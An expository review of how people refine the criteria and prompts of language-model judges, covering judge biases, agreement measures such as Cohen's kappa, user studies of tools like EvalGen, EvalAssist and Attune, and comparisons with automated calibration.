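# Human-in-the-loop refinement of automated judges: how people correct evaluation criteria, and how much human effort is saved

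## Automated judges and the places where people correct them

An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems in place of a person. Developers use one when no program can check the outputs against a single right answer, as with a summary, a reply to a customer, or a software change that no test covers. Human grades remain the standard for such work, but they are slow to collect and cost money again with every new model, prompt or use. A judge can grade thousands of outputs overnight, but it can also err in the same direction on thousands of them, so teams have people correct it. Two practical questions with financial consequences are whether these corrections work better than adjustment by an algorithm, and how much human labour remains afterwards.

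Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, treat the judge as a function with up to four inputs and three outputs. The inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to be judged and, optionally, reference material such as a model answer. The outputs are a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the item. In practice the inputs are mostly text in a prompt. Suppose a company has a model write one-line notes on customer calls. The judge prompt might run:

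> Below is a note on a customer call. Criterion: the note contains no personal information, such as a name, address or phone number. Answer PASS or FAIL, then explain your answer in one sentence.

The judge might fail the note "Mrs Okafor's parcel is late and she wants a refund" because it includes the customer's surname. A support manager could well object, because staff need the surname to find the order. The judge applied the criterion as written, so the criterion needs fixing.

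A criterion is one stated quality of this kind. A rubric is the full written set of criteria, with score levels and rules. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics from atomic ones. Analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and tone, each from 1 to 5. Atomic rubrics break quality into yes-or-no statements like the one above.

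The call-note prompt scores one output at a time. The main alternative is to show the judge two outputs and ask which fits the criterion better. Comparing every pair among $N$ outputs takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, so ten outputs need 45. EvalAssist, an IBM tool for writing and testing criteria, offers both methods, and its pairwise mode ranks outputs by the share of comparisons they win. Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) report in *EvalAssist* that users preferred scoring when they wanted control and comparison when the task was more subjective. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods can contradict each other, since an output scored 5 may lose a direct comparison to one scored 4. They add that pairwise verdicts can also be inconsistent, because a judge that prefers A to B and B to C may not prefer A to C.

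### Why judges need correcting

Order bias is the easiest fault to demonstrate, because swapping two answers may change the verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judge models pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly on a rerun, so consistency does not show that a judge is fair. The evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, but they used a single prompt template. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five models on controlled pairs and found that three favoured longer answers and one, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured shorter ones; formatting had a much larger effect than order. Self-preference is the tendency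 to give higher marks to outputs from the same model or its relatives. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which the more advanced models showed no less of it. Finally, verdicts depend on how the question is worded, a weakness that Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* lists beside order effects. This sensitivity also lets people correct a judge by rewriting its prompt.

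### Where people enter

People can write the criteria, grade examples, edit the judge, or check its verdicts.

Writing criteria can take a lot of work. A survey by Chen and colleagues reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in the HealthBench test, about ten per conversation. Few teams can afford that much expert work. In a cheaper method described in the survey, a language model drafts the rubric and experts revise it once. Ashktorab and colleagues observed that some ordinary users fit a criterion so closely to one example that it suited little else, while others wrote so vaguely that the judge had to interpret the key terms. People also change their criteria as they grade, which researchers call criteria drift.

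To grade an example, a person records the verdict a good judge should give. EvalAssist users can enter an expected result for each test output, and the tool displays it beside the judge's verdict and explanation. One of the tool's own examples is a summary of an article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*. The human expected a "Yes", but the judge answered "No" because the summary merely copied the article's first two paragraphs, which is a reasonable objection. Disagreements like this help a team find problems, but somebody still has to decide whether to change the expected result or the judge.

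People can edit a judge by rewriting its instructions, adding graded examples to its prompt, moving the pass mark or replacing the underlying model. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a study of how faithfully models report their input data, includes a typical example. The researchers graded a sample by hand without seeing the judge's scores, to avoid anchoring (being influenced by a verdict seen first). They then revised the judge's prompt repeatedly until the judge followed their guidelines and matched their grades more closely.

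The last step is checking verdicts once the judge is in use. People may sample at random, or look only at cases that the judge flags or where its confidence is low. But people can miss faults too. In *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta of judges for AI-written code, two teams of engineers reviewed 56 code changes without knowing how each had fared in hidden tests. They saw only the title, summary and code, and spent about five minutes on each change. Of the 36 changes that had failed the tests, one team failed to mark 33 as incorrect and the other failed to mark 32. If the evidence is missing from the judge's input, a person looking at the same material will probably miss the fault too, and rewording the prompt will not help.

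### What counts as human effort

A claim that a judge saves human work may count one of the following costs and omit the rest.

- Labels to build the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes* used 540 hand-graded outputs to tune its prompt.
- Time spent editing: reading disagreements, arguing about them, rewriting the rubric and running it again. This is harder to count than labels.
- Labels to validate the judge, on outputs that nobody used for tuning. The same study set aside 108.
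- Review of flagged cases. At MagicSchool, a maker of AI tools for schools, false alarms came to dominate the flags and used up scarce analyst time, as Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes.
- Upkeep when the system under evaluation changes, or when the judge model does.

One-off experiments don't measure the work of keeping a judge up to date, which can be considerable. Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated the judge of a code-writing agent after the agent's workflow had changed. On 17 recent code changes, agreement with the real outcomes rose from 0.16 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On 16 older changes, the previous judge was far better, at 0.50 against the new judge's −0.02. The samples are tiny, but as expected, each judge did better on the workflow whose outputs were used to calibrate it.

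In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call the general problem judge drift, a loss of agreement that can occur even when the judge does not change. They ran judges through streams of 500 conversation turns in which the mix of human scores shifted abruptly after item 214, while algorithms periodically rewrote the judge prompt. All twelve set-ups lost part of their lead over the original prompt right after the shift but were ahead of it by the end. On one type of stream, for example, a set-up that rewrote only the rubric went from 58% less error than the original prompt to 12% more, and finished with 25% less. Norman and colleagues warn that the judge model can also change, because providers update hosted models, sometimes silently.

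Human labels used to build a judge should be counted separately from those used to validate it. A team might build a decent judge from 20 labels and then need several hundred more before it could rely on the judge's scores. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects many judge scores with a few human labels, reduces the number of labels needed for a trustworthy result but not the effort of building the judge.

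### Three meanings of "automated"

"Automated" calibration sometimes means that people supply no labels at all. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) does this for judges that handle images as well as text. Kleinkop and colleagues mention another method, the Prompt Duel Optimizer, in which a language model compares candidate prompts and picks the winners, so the results depend on how good that model is. People may also contribute indirectly, since many judges learn from large commercial models that rely heavily on human annotation. The judge at Meta is a borderline case, because its labels came from whether each code change was merged or abandoned. Its builders did not have to label anything, but in many cases a person had made the decision, often for reasons unrelated to the code. A second model screened the labels and set aside 60% of the changes abandoned after review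 because it could not explain the outcome from the material it was given.

More often, an algorithm does the rewriting and people supply the scores that the judge should match. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a DSPy optimizer added human-graded examples to the judge's prompt. With 20 graded samples for optimization and another 10 for checking, alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten samples are too few to tell how much of that gain would hold on other samples. All five optimizers in *PromptOps* also used human reference scores, which were available immediately for every turn. Kleinkop and colleagues concede that real feedback would be sparser, later and noisier. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) deliberately keeps human labels and adjusts the judge's scores afterwards without changing the model's weights. The stated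 reason is that this preserves some of the quality of human grading without the labour of retraining.

A judge can also be used as shipped. Google's evaluation service supplies a model such as Gemini already configured for judging, which users may customise through its prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization*. Using the judge unchanged requires no labels or editing time, but it must still be validated. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested thirteen models as judges and found reasonable alignment with people only in the best and largest, whose scores still differed from human ones by up to 5 points.

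Most "automated" calibration uses human labels, so when it is compared with human refinement, people usually grade outputs under both methods. The methods differ in whether a person or an algorithm then rewrites the rubric. A fair test would give both methods the same labels and count the hours spent editing.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. Correlation, which suits numerical scores, measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores any constant offset, so a judge that marks every output exactly one point below the human has a correlation of 1 and a percent agreement of zero. Such offsets are fairly common. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes*, two judges scored fluency 0.50 and 0.72 points lower on average than the human annotators did. An offset may do no harm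 when a team only wants to rank two systems, but it matters a good deal when outputs have to reach a pass mark.

Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportions of "good" and "bad". *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on judges recommends chance-corrected measures because a lenient judge looks accurate when most test items are valid. An example in which a person calls 90 of 100 outputs good and 10 bad shows the problem.

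| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: good | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Human: bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The two agree on 88 + 2 = 90 outputs, so $p_o = 0.90$. Chance agreement is $0.90 \times 0.96 + 0.10 \times 0.04 = 0.868$. Kappa is therefore $0.032 / 0.132$, or about 0.24. The judge missed eight of the ten bad outputs, which are presumably the ones the team built it to find. A judge that passed everything would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be zero. If half the outputs had been good and half bad, with five errors in each direction, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

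Something similar happens with real data. One test set in *AutoRefine* held 72 successes and 13 failures, so a judge that passed every item would agree with the outcomes 85% of the time. It would score −0.08 on Scott's pi, an agreement measure similar to kappa.

A judge's kappa also needs to be compared with the kappa between humans, because people disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, which leaves little room for the judge to improve.

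Percent agreement and kappa can differ for reasons other than chance. Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, with a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the difference to chance. But if the verdicts "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out. Their results on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, are easier to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B matched 66% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.28, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96%, with a kappa of 0.88.

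Kappa is unstable when bad outputs are rare. If the judge in the table had caught one more of the ten bad outputs, its kappa would have risen from 0.24 to 0.36. A steadier figure requires more bad outputs in the validation set, and if one output in ten is bad, a team must grade about 500 random outputs to find 50 bad ones. The team could save labour by selecting likely failures, but agreement on that set would no longer represent agreement on ordinary outputs. For example, with the same error rates on an even mix of good and bad outputs, the judge in the table would agree with the human only 59% of the time.

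## What practitioners do when they refine criteria: interview and user studies

Researchers have mostly studied how practitioners refine criteria by giving a few of them a tool and asking them to think aloud while they use it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, presented EvalGen, which helps a developer turn loose preferences into automated checks, and watched nine practitioners try it. Most later studies of criteria start from their findings.

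### One loop with EvalGen

EvalGen runs inside ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. The developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. The study used a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet, excluding hashtags, and describe each in one sentence. The batch contained the outputs for 100 tweets.

GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as a limit on length. The developer edits these criteria, removes any that don't matter and adds any that are missing. The developer also chooses whether to check each criterion with Python code, which suits a word limit, or with a language model, which suits qualities like tone.

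GPT-4 then writes several candidate pass/fail checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs each one on the whole batch as soon as it is ready. Writing several makes it more likely that at least one will match what the developer meant. It also allows for faulty checks, since GPT-4 sometimes calls Python functions that don't exist.

While waiting for this to finish, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, so any check that fails that output drops in the ranking. A thumbs-down carries less information, because it does not identify the criterion that the output broke. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that look bad and outputs that look fine. An output looks bad if checks fail it, especially checks that pass nearly everything else. The choice of outputs matters a lot when there are few grades. In a trial with 16 grades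 per run, picking outputs at random produced checks whose quality varied widely from run to run. The developer can stop at any time by pressing a button labelled "I'm Tired".

For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate check that best matches the grades. A report card shows how well each check and the whole set did. The developer can then run the chosen checks on all the outputs, look through the results and start again.

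The report card describes the whole set with two numbers. Coverage is the share of the outputs a person calls bad that the checks also fail. The false failure rate is the share of the outputs a person calls good that the checks wrongly fail:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{bad outputs that at least one check fails}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

$$\text{false failure rate} = \frac{\text{good outputs that at least one check fails}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

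Shankar and colleagues combine the two into a single score, which they call alignment, by taking a harmonic mean:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{false failure rate})}{\text{coverage} + (1 - \text{false failure rate})}$$

The judge in the kappa example above failed 2 of the 10 bad outputs and 2 of the 90 good ones. Its coverage is 0.20 and its false failure rate is 0.02, so its alignment is 0.33, even though it agreed with the human on 90% of outputs.

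An output fails if it fails any one check, so adding a check cannot lower coverage or the false failure rate. If four checks each wrongly fail 10% of good outputs, independently of one another, together they fail about 34% of them.

The report card also tends to overstate how well the checks perform, because EvalGen calculates it from the same grades it used to choose them. It is based on very few bad outputs. If a developer has given four thumbs-down, catching or missing one of those outputs changes coverage by 25 percentage points.

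### Nine practitioners at work

The nine participants were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, start-up executives and consultants, all with experience building products on language models. They had answered a Twitter post about validating validators, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most. Each had up to 40 minutes with the tool.

Six of the nine participants asked for suggested criteria straight away, and a seventh did so after writing one criterion. The other two first graded 5 to 10 outputs each, with 2 to 4 thumbs-down, and then asked for suggestions. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. Participants generally removed some suggestions, added one or two criteria of their own and then graded outputs while GPT-4 wrote the checks. Some stopped grading after 10 outputs, while others continued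 for up to ten minutes.

The participants came to favour grading first. One of the two who had graded first found rules that the prompt did not contain. Another, who had started from the suggestions, told the researchers they should make everyone look at 20 examples before anything else.

Only three of the nine participants repeated the loop. More than half said they would have liked to if they had had more time, so the 40-minute limit explains part of this, but some stopped because they were satisfied or tired.

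Nearly everyone tested the finished checks by looking for outputs the checks had failed. EvalGen shows the results in a table, with a row for each output and a column for each check. Eight participants went down the columns looking for failures, which is a good way to find outputs that were failed by mistake. Only one read across the rows, output by output, which is how to find bad outputs that every check has passed. Focusing on failures is understandable, since a row of passes gives no reason to look closer, but passing a bad output is often a more serious error than failing a good one.

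At the end, participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions [checks] aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The nine ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, an average of 3.8, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Several participants said things like "I guess" as they graded.

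Some mismatches arose simply because the nine participants, who all had a criterion against hashtags, did not all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, and another wanted it to extract Nike without the symbol. Both ended up with the same code check, which looked for the hash character in the output. It matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. Every candidate check relied on the same reading of the criterion, so more grading would not have helped. The first participant needed to reword the criterion, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades could not reveal that.

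### Criteria drift

At least five of the nine participants changed their criteria while they graded. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" and saw it happen in two ways.

Some participants added a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. EvalGen made this awkward because they had to wait for all the checks to finish, go past the report card and start the process again.

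Participants also changed what their existing criteria meant. Two required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs copied hashtags from the tweet while others named the same brand without the symbol. This participant began to wonder what the hashtag rule was for, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

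When a criterion changes meaning, earlier grades become unreliable. If someone grades ten outputs under the strict rule and ten more under the lenient one, no check can satisfy both standards. EvalGen let people revise their grades, and several did. One participant instead twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistency makes sense when labelling data to a fixed standard, but here it gave the tool grades based on a rule the participant no longer held.

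Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs. They doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled them, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to the law, where courts keep refining a standard as cases come in. Sessions of 40 minutes are too short to test that prediction. If they are right, any method that fits a judge to a fixed set of expert labels has a problem, since such methods depend on the experts' criteria already being settled.

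### Learning or overfitting

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded people's criteria before and after they read any outputs. They then raised the objection that people who change their criteria may only be reacting to the handful of outputs they happened to see, rather than learning what they want.

The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each person worked on three prompts from one field, such as a request for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease. They first spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. Then they read three answers by different models and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. Five language models went through the same two steps.

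Experts, lay users and models produced different criteria for judging an answer. Experts drew on professional knowledge. For example, one dietitian set limits for added sugar, fibre and protein in a breakfast cereal. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and cost. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt.

People wrote roughly as many criteria after reading the answers as before, but the topics changed. Before reading, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or whether the answer was understandable. Afterwards, they each wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about understandability. The average number of criteria that called for follow-up questions to the client fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

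Some of the additions look like improvements. A dietitian who saw an answer recommend diets she considered harmful added "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling." Others seem to copy features of the answer being shown. After one answer opened with a verdict on whether a cereal was a good choice, a dietitian required answers to give that verdict right away. The language models did this most. One wrote a criterion that named the brand of cereal in the answer, so it could not apply to any other product.

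Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely and does badly on anything new. They recommend that experts write their criteria from the task alone and later, if the budget allows, review the outputs slowly and critically. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to look at 20 examples first. To support their positions, Shankar and colleagues cite instructors who revise their rubrics as they mark, while Szymanski and colleagues cite guidance that teachers should write the rubric before they read any student work.

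The before-and-after design cannot show how many of the new criteria came from reading the answers. In the second phase, everyone read the answers, but the researchers also invited them to refine or add criteria. Some of the new criteria may have come from that invitation and the extra fifteen minutes. A comparison group with the same extra time but no answers would have shown how many. The researchers also did not test whether the later criteria produced a more accurate judge than the earlier ones.

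Testing revised criteria on new outputs would help to distinguish learning from overfitting. Suppose a dietitian writes criteria from the prompt, then revises them after reading one batch of answers. Researchers could have the same judge use each version to grade a second batch, written by other models for other clients. If the dietitian had learned something general, the revised criteria should match expert opinion better on the second batch too. Grades from experts who had never seen the first batch would be a fairer standard than the dietitian's own, which now follow the revised criteria and would favour them almost automatically.

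Researchers could also split a group of experts in two and show each half a different batch. Similar revisions from both halves would suggest learning, while rules about the quirks of each half's own batch would suggest overfitting. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues ran either kind of test.

New criteria are probably easier to defend than loosened ones. It is simple to check whether a rule against fad diets is useful by counting how often new answers break it. The change from "all proper nouns" to "most" is more worrying because it moved the standard towards what GPT-3.5 Turbo happened to produce. The same participants might well have kept the strict rule if they had seen a stronger model's output.

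### Recognising a bad output and explaining it

Tools that require criteria in advance have a different problem. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners as they used EvaluLLM, a forerunner of EvalAssist. EvaluLLM compares outputs in pairs and ranks models by their wins. The practitioners' task was to find the best model for writing news headlines, and they had to type their criteria into an empty box before they could see any headlines.

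One participant got stuck for that reason. Another said it was hard to phrase criteria so that the model would understand them, and "hard in your own mind" to work out what made a title good. Some people typed in a step-by-step grading procedure, although the tool needed only the criteria. Many wanted templates they could adapt. Participants tended to start with accuracy and leave style for later, the same order in which their clients' concerns arose. Clients often gave little help at the start, and one participant estimated that about 80% of them arrive without a clear specification.

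Participants also wanted to know when they had done enough, and one said, "Tell me when to quit." EvaluLLM could calculate how often the judge agreed with choices users made without seeing the models' names, but participants wanted this figure to update as they graded. One planned to refine the judge until its agreement with human annotators was decent and then "let it go wild". Most teams probably work this way. But EvaluLLM's test set had ten examples, so decent agreement could easily be luck.

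People can still struggle to write criteria after seeing the outputs. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people, four of them professional software engineers, 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital's intake chatbot and 20 minutes to write criteria for the chatbot. The participants easily picked out bad replies but struggled to say what was wrong with them. One paused at a reply that used the phrase "it sucks" and could say only that the replies "should not be like that".

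Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. Two liked the chatbot to open with some sympathy, while a third wanted it to get straight to the point. Their criteria sometimes conflicted, and they asked for a way to rank or weight them. One said safety should override everything else when the stakes were high.

MetricMate, the tool that came out of this study, lets users drag outputs into groups before they can name what the outputs in each group have in common. A language model then suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. This could well help someone who can recognize a bad reply but can't explain what makes it bad. Users may accept a plausible explanation that was never their reason, so the tool also shows examples that pass and fail each suggested criterion.

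### Changing the criterion, the judge or one's own answer

Ashktorab and colleagues logged the changes that fifteen IBM practitioners made in EvalAssist. Each practitioner completed six tasks. They judged article summaries, the inclusiveness of office-party emails and the faithfulness of a chatbot's answers to company documents, each once by direct scoring and once by pairwise comparison. They stopped when they were satisfied with their criteria.

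Participants were satisfied after few runs. They ran the judge 131 times over 90 tasks, so at least 49 tasks must have ended after a single run. Direct scoring led to 0.72 more runs per task than pairwise comparison, roughly 1.8 compared with 1.1, so people who used pairwise comparison hardly ever revised anything and reran the judge.

With direct scoring, the most common change was to make the definition more specific (37% of changes). One participant first required an email to be inclusive and mention several holidays, then added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". The second most common change was to switch to another judge model (18%). Participants also changed the scale. One cut "Absolutely, Somewhat, No" to "Yes, No", and another expanded "Yes, No" into four grades from "Excellent" to "Poor".

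Two things may explain why direct scoring prompted more revision. It has more parts to adjust, since every level of the scale needs a definition. Its explanations were also easier to find on the screen, and participants rated them 0.73 points more helpful on a five-point scale. The extra runs had no clear benefit. Ashktorab and colleagues found no significant difference between direct scoring and pairwise comparison in how much people agreed with the judge, how much they trusted it or how hard they found the work. Seven participants preferred direct scoring, four preferred pairwise comparison and four said it depended on the task.

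The task mattered more. Participants rated summaries as harder work than the chatbot's answers, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale. Agreement with the judge also seemed to vary by task, but with 15 participants the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Part of the trouble was that people interpreted the same word in incompatible ways. Some thought an inclusive email had to mention every holiday, while others thought it had to mention none. One participant took inclusiveness to be about money and required gifts to cost no more than $40. No judge could apply all of these definitions at once, however well tuned, so a team has to agree on what the word means before it starts working on the prompt.

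Partway through a task, some participants revised the results they had told EvalAssist to expect, because the judge's explanations had convinced them. One said that the judge was "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". They may have been correcting honest mistakes, or they may have been anchoring on the judge's answers. Either way, agreement rises without any change to the judge, so a rising agreement score in a tool of this kind is weak evidence that the judge has come to judge more like the person.

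Rewriting the criteria did not always work, either. The explanations showed one participant faults in the judge that several rounds of revision did not fix.

### Correcting scores directly with Attune

The most recent of these tools is meant to make the effect of a correction predictable. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first studied 12 people who had used language models as judges in company systems. Participants used a simple chat interface to score records such as essays, CVs or notes on injured patients. Whenever a participant asked for a change, the system rewrote the scoring prompt and rescored every record.

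Participants could not predict what a request would do. One wanted a small local change, but the model rescored everything. Another expected a sweeping change, but very few records changed. A third got a different spread of scores from an identical prompt. Participants who had expert scores for comparison worked systematically, and one started with the records where the model's scores differed most from the experts'. Those working on subjective tasks, without expert scores, had trouble telling whether they were making progress.

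The researchers then built Attune, which does not ask a model for scores at all. A language model compares many pairs of records and gives its reasons each time. The system merges those reasons into a list of criteria. It then looks for the set of scores that contradicts as few of the comparisons as possible:

$$\min \sum_k w_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the scores contradict comparison $k$ and 0 if they respect it. The weight $w_k$ is 2 for a tie and 1 for a win. If record A beat record B in comparison $k$, the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ must satisfy

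$$s_A - s_B \geq 1 - M v_k$$

where $M$ is just large enough to switch the condition off when $v_k$ is 1. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No scores can satisfy all three preferences, so the solver overrides one of them and pays a penalty of 1.

The solver must satisfy every correction a user makes. If a user drags a patient from score 1 to score 3, the solver keeps that patient at 3 and recalculates the other scores accordingly. Users can also add or delete criteria, edit the rules that link criteria to scores, or choose a target distribution of scores. Attune converts requests typed in the chat into a plan of such steps and waits for the user's approval.

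Eight experts, including an emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and three teaching assistants, each tried Attune for 35 to 40 minutes on a task close to their own work. Each scored 3 to 8 records themselves as a small validation set. Five people added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. They made these changes near the start and rarely returned to the list of criteria. After that they spent most of their time on scores and rules, and each made one to three requests through the chat.

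This looks very different from the drift that Shankar and colleagues saw with EvalGen, but the two findings may not conflict. Attune's model had compared records from across the collection before users saw any criteria, so the list reflected the data from the start. One teaching assistant liked this because marking without a rubric, or with one provided in advance, had made it easy to be too harsh on the first few essays. The interface also discouraged revision, because users could add or delete a criterion but could not edit its definition. Several had to delete criteria and add them again in new words.

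Some of the drift may have moved from the criteria to the rules for combining them. The surgeon wanted altered consciousness to count for more in an alcohol overdose than in an injury. One of the teaching assistants wanted to add two points for personal reflection and subtract one for each grammatical error. Both kept their criteria but changed their minds about how to combine them, or at least discovered their preferences when they saw the criteria combined wrongly.

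Users quickly trusted the list of criteria, sometimes for poor reasons. When they added a criterion and Attune marked it false for every record, they took this as a sign that the original list was complete. The model could just as well have failed to recognise the quality they had in mind.

The validation sets are too small to measure accuracy. If a judge matched a person on five out of five randomly chosen records, its true accuracy could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. People also tended to mark records where they disagreed with the score, rather than a random sample, so the judge's agreement on that set started low and almost any rescoring would look like progress. A few marked records are still useful because they show at once if a later change has broken a case that the user cares about. The surgeon found even four or five patients helpful for comparing one attempt with the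 next.

On average, the eight experts gave both the quality of the scores and their own sense of control 4.0 out of 5.

### How far think-aloud sessions can go

Small studies are good at finding where people get stuck. If one practitioner in five has a certain difficulty, a study of nine people has an 87% chance of including at least one who has it, and thinking aloud makes the difficulty visible. The studies also found the same difficulties with different tools and tasks. In several of them, people struggled to write criteria in advance and revised them after seeing real outputs.

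It is much harder to say how common a behaviour is among practitioners in general. Five of nine people showed criteria drift, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 86% for the true share. The studies are also not fully independent. EvalGen and Attune share three authors, EvaluLLM and EvalAssist share most of theirs, and MetricMate shares authors with both EvalAssist and the study of dietitians and teachers. The EvalGen, EvaluLLM, EvalAssist and Attune researchers also observed people using tools the researchers had built, and participants may have been polite about those tools.

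None of the sessions measured whether the finished judge was accurate. That would require someone other than the person who tuned the judge to grade outputs that had not been used for tuning. Participants' ratings are no substitute, because a person can feel in control of a judge that is wrong. The EvalGen and Attune papers report separate accuracy tests on labelled data, with the automated methods SPADE and GEPA as comparisons.

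None of the studies measured hours saved, and none had a second group do the same job by hand. Grading 100 short outputs by hand might not take much longer than a 40-minute session with EvalGen, so any saving would have to come from the thousands of outputs after that, minus the time people spend keeping the checks up to date. One EvalGen participant asked whether maintaining their checks over time would mean repeating the entire process, which a single session could not show.

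## Controlled comparisons of human-refined and automatically calibrated judges

To find out whether human refinement makes a judge more accurate than an algorithm would, researchers have to test both on labelled data. The EvalGen and Attune papers each report such a test against an automated method, but neither test involved outside users. The EvalGen team played the user themselves, and the Attune team simulated one from the correct scores. A study of another tool, iRULER, recruited real users but did not compare the tool with an optimizer. Other researchers have tried to manage with few or no human labels.

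### Choosing the criteria by hand

SPADE, the automated method in the EvalGen test, uses no human input on which criteria matter. A language model derives criteria and candidate checks from the developer's prompt. SPADE then looks for the smallest set of checks that covers all the criteria and keeps the false failure rate under a limit. In EvalGen, a person edits the criteria before the system selects checks.

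Shankar and colleagues ran both on two tasks. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted six kinds of information from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details. In the second, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews, and was not supposed to mention weaknesses. Two of the researchers graded every output.

| Task | Method | Outputs | Bad outputs | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
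|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | EvalGen | 84 | 27 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Medical | SPADE | 84 | 27 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Products | EvalGen | 100 | 49 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66.46% |
| Products | SPADE | 100 | 49 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54.35% |

For EvalGen on the product descriptions, the alignment formula gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.73 \times (1 - 0.39)}{0.73 + (1 - 0.39)} = \frac{0.8906}{1.34} \approx 0.665$$

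EvalGen's checks caught 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, and SPADE's caught 24. Each set wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. On the medical task the two methods tied, and each missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs.

The alignment scores make the checks look better than they are, because a coin toss would score 50%. It would fail half of the bad outputs and half of the good ones, and the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. Coverage minus the false failure rate is more informative, because a coin toss would score zero. On the product task, EvalGen's checks failed bad descriptions 34 percentage points more often than good ones, while SPADE's failed them only 10 points more often. On the medical task, the difference was 23 points for both. All four sets of checks therefore did better than chance, but few teams would want to rely on any of them.

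EvalGen did this while choosing its checks with only 16 grades per task, whereas SPADE used the grades for all 84 or 100 outputs. SPADE was also tuned and tested on the same outputs, which should have inflated its scores.

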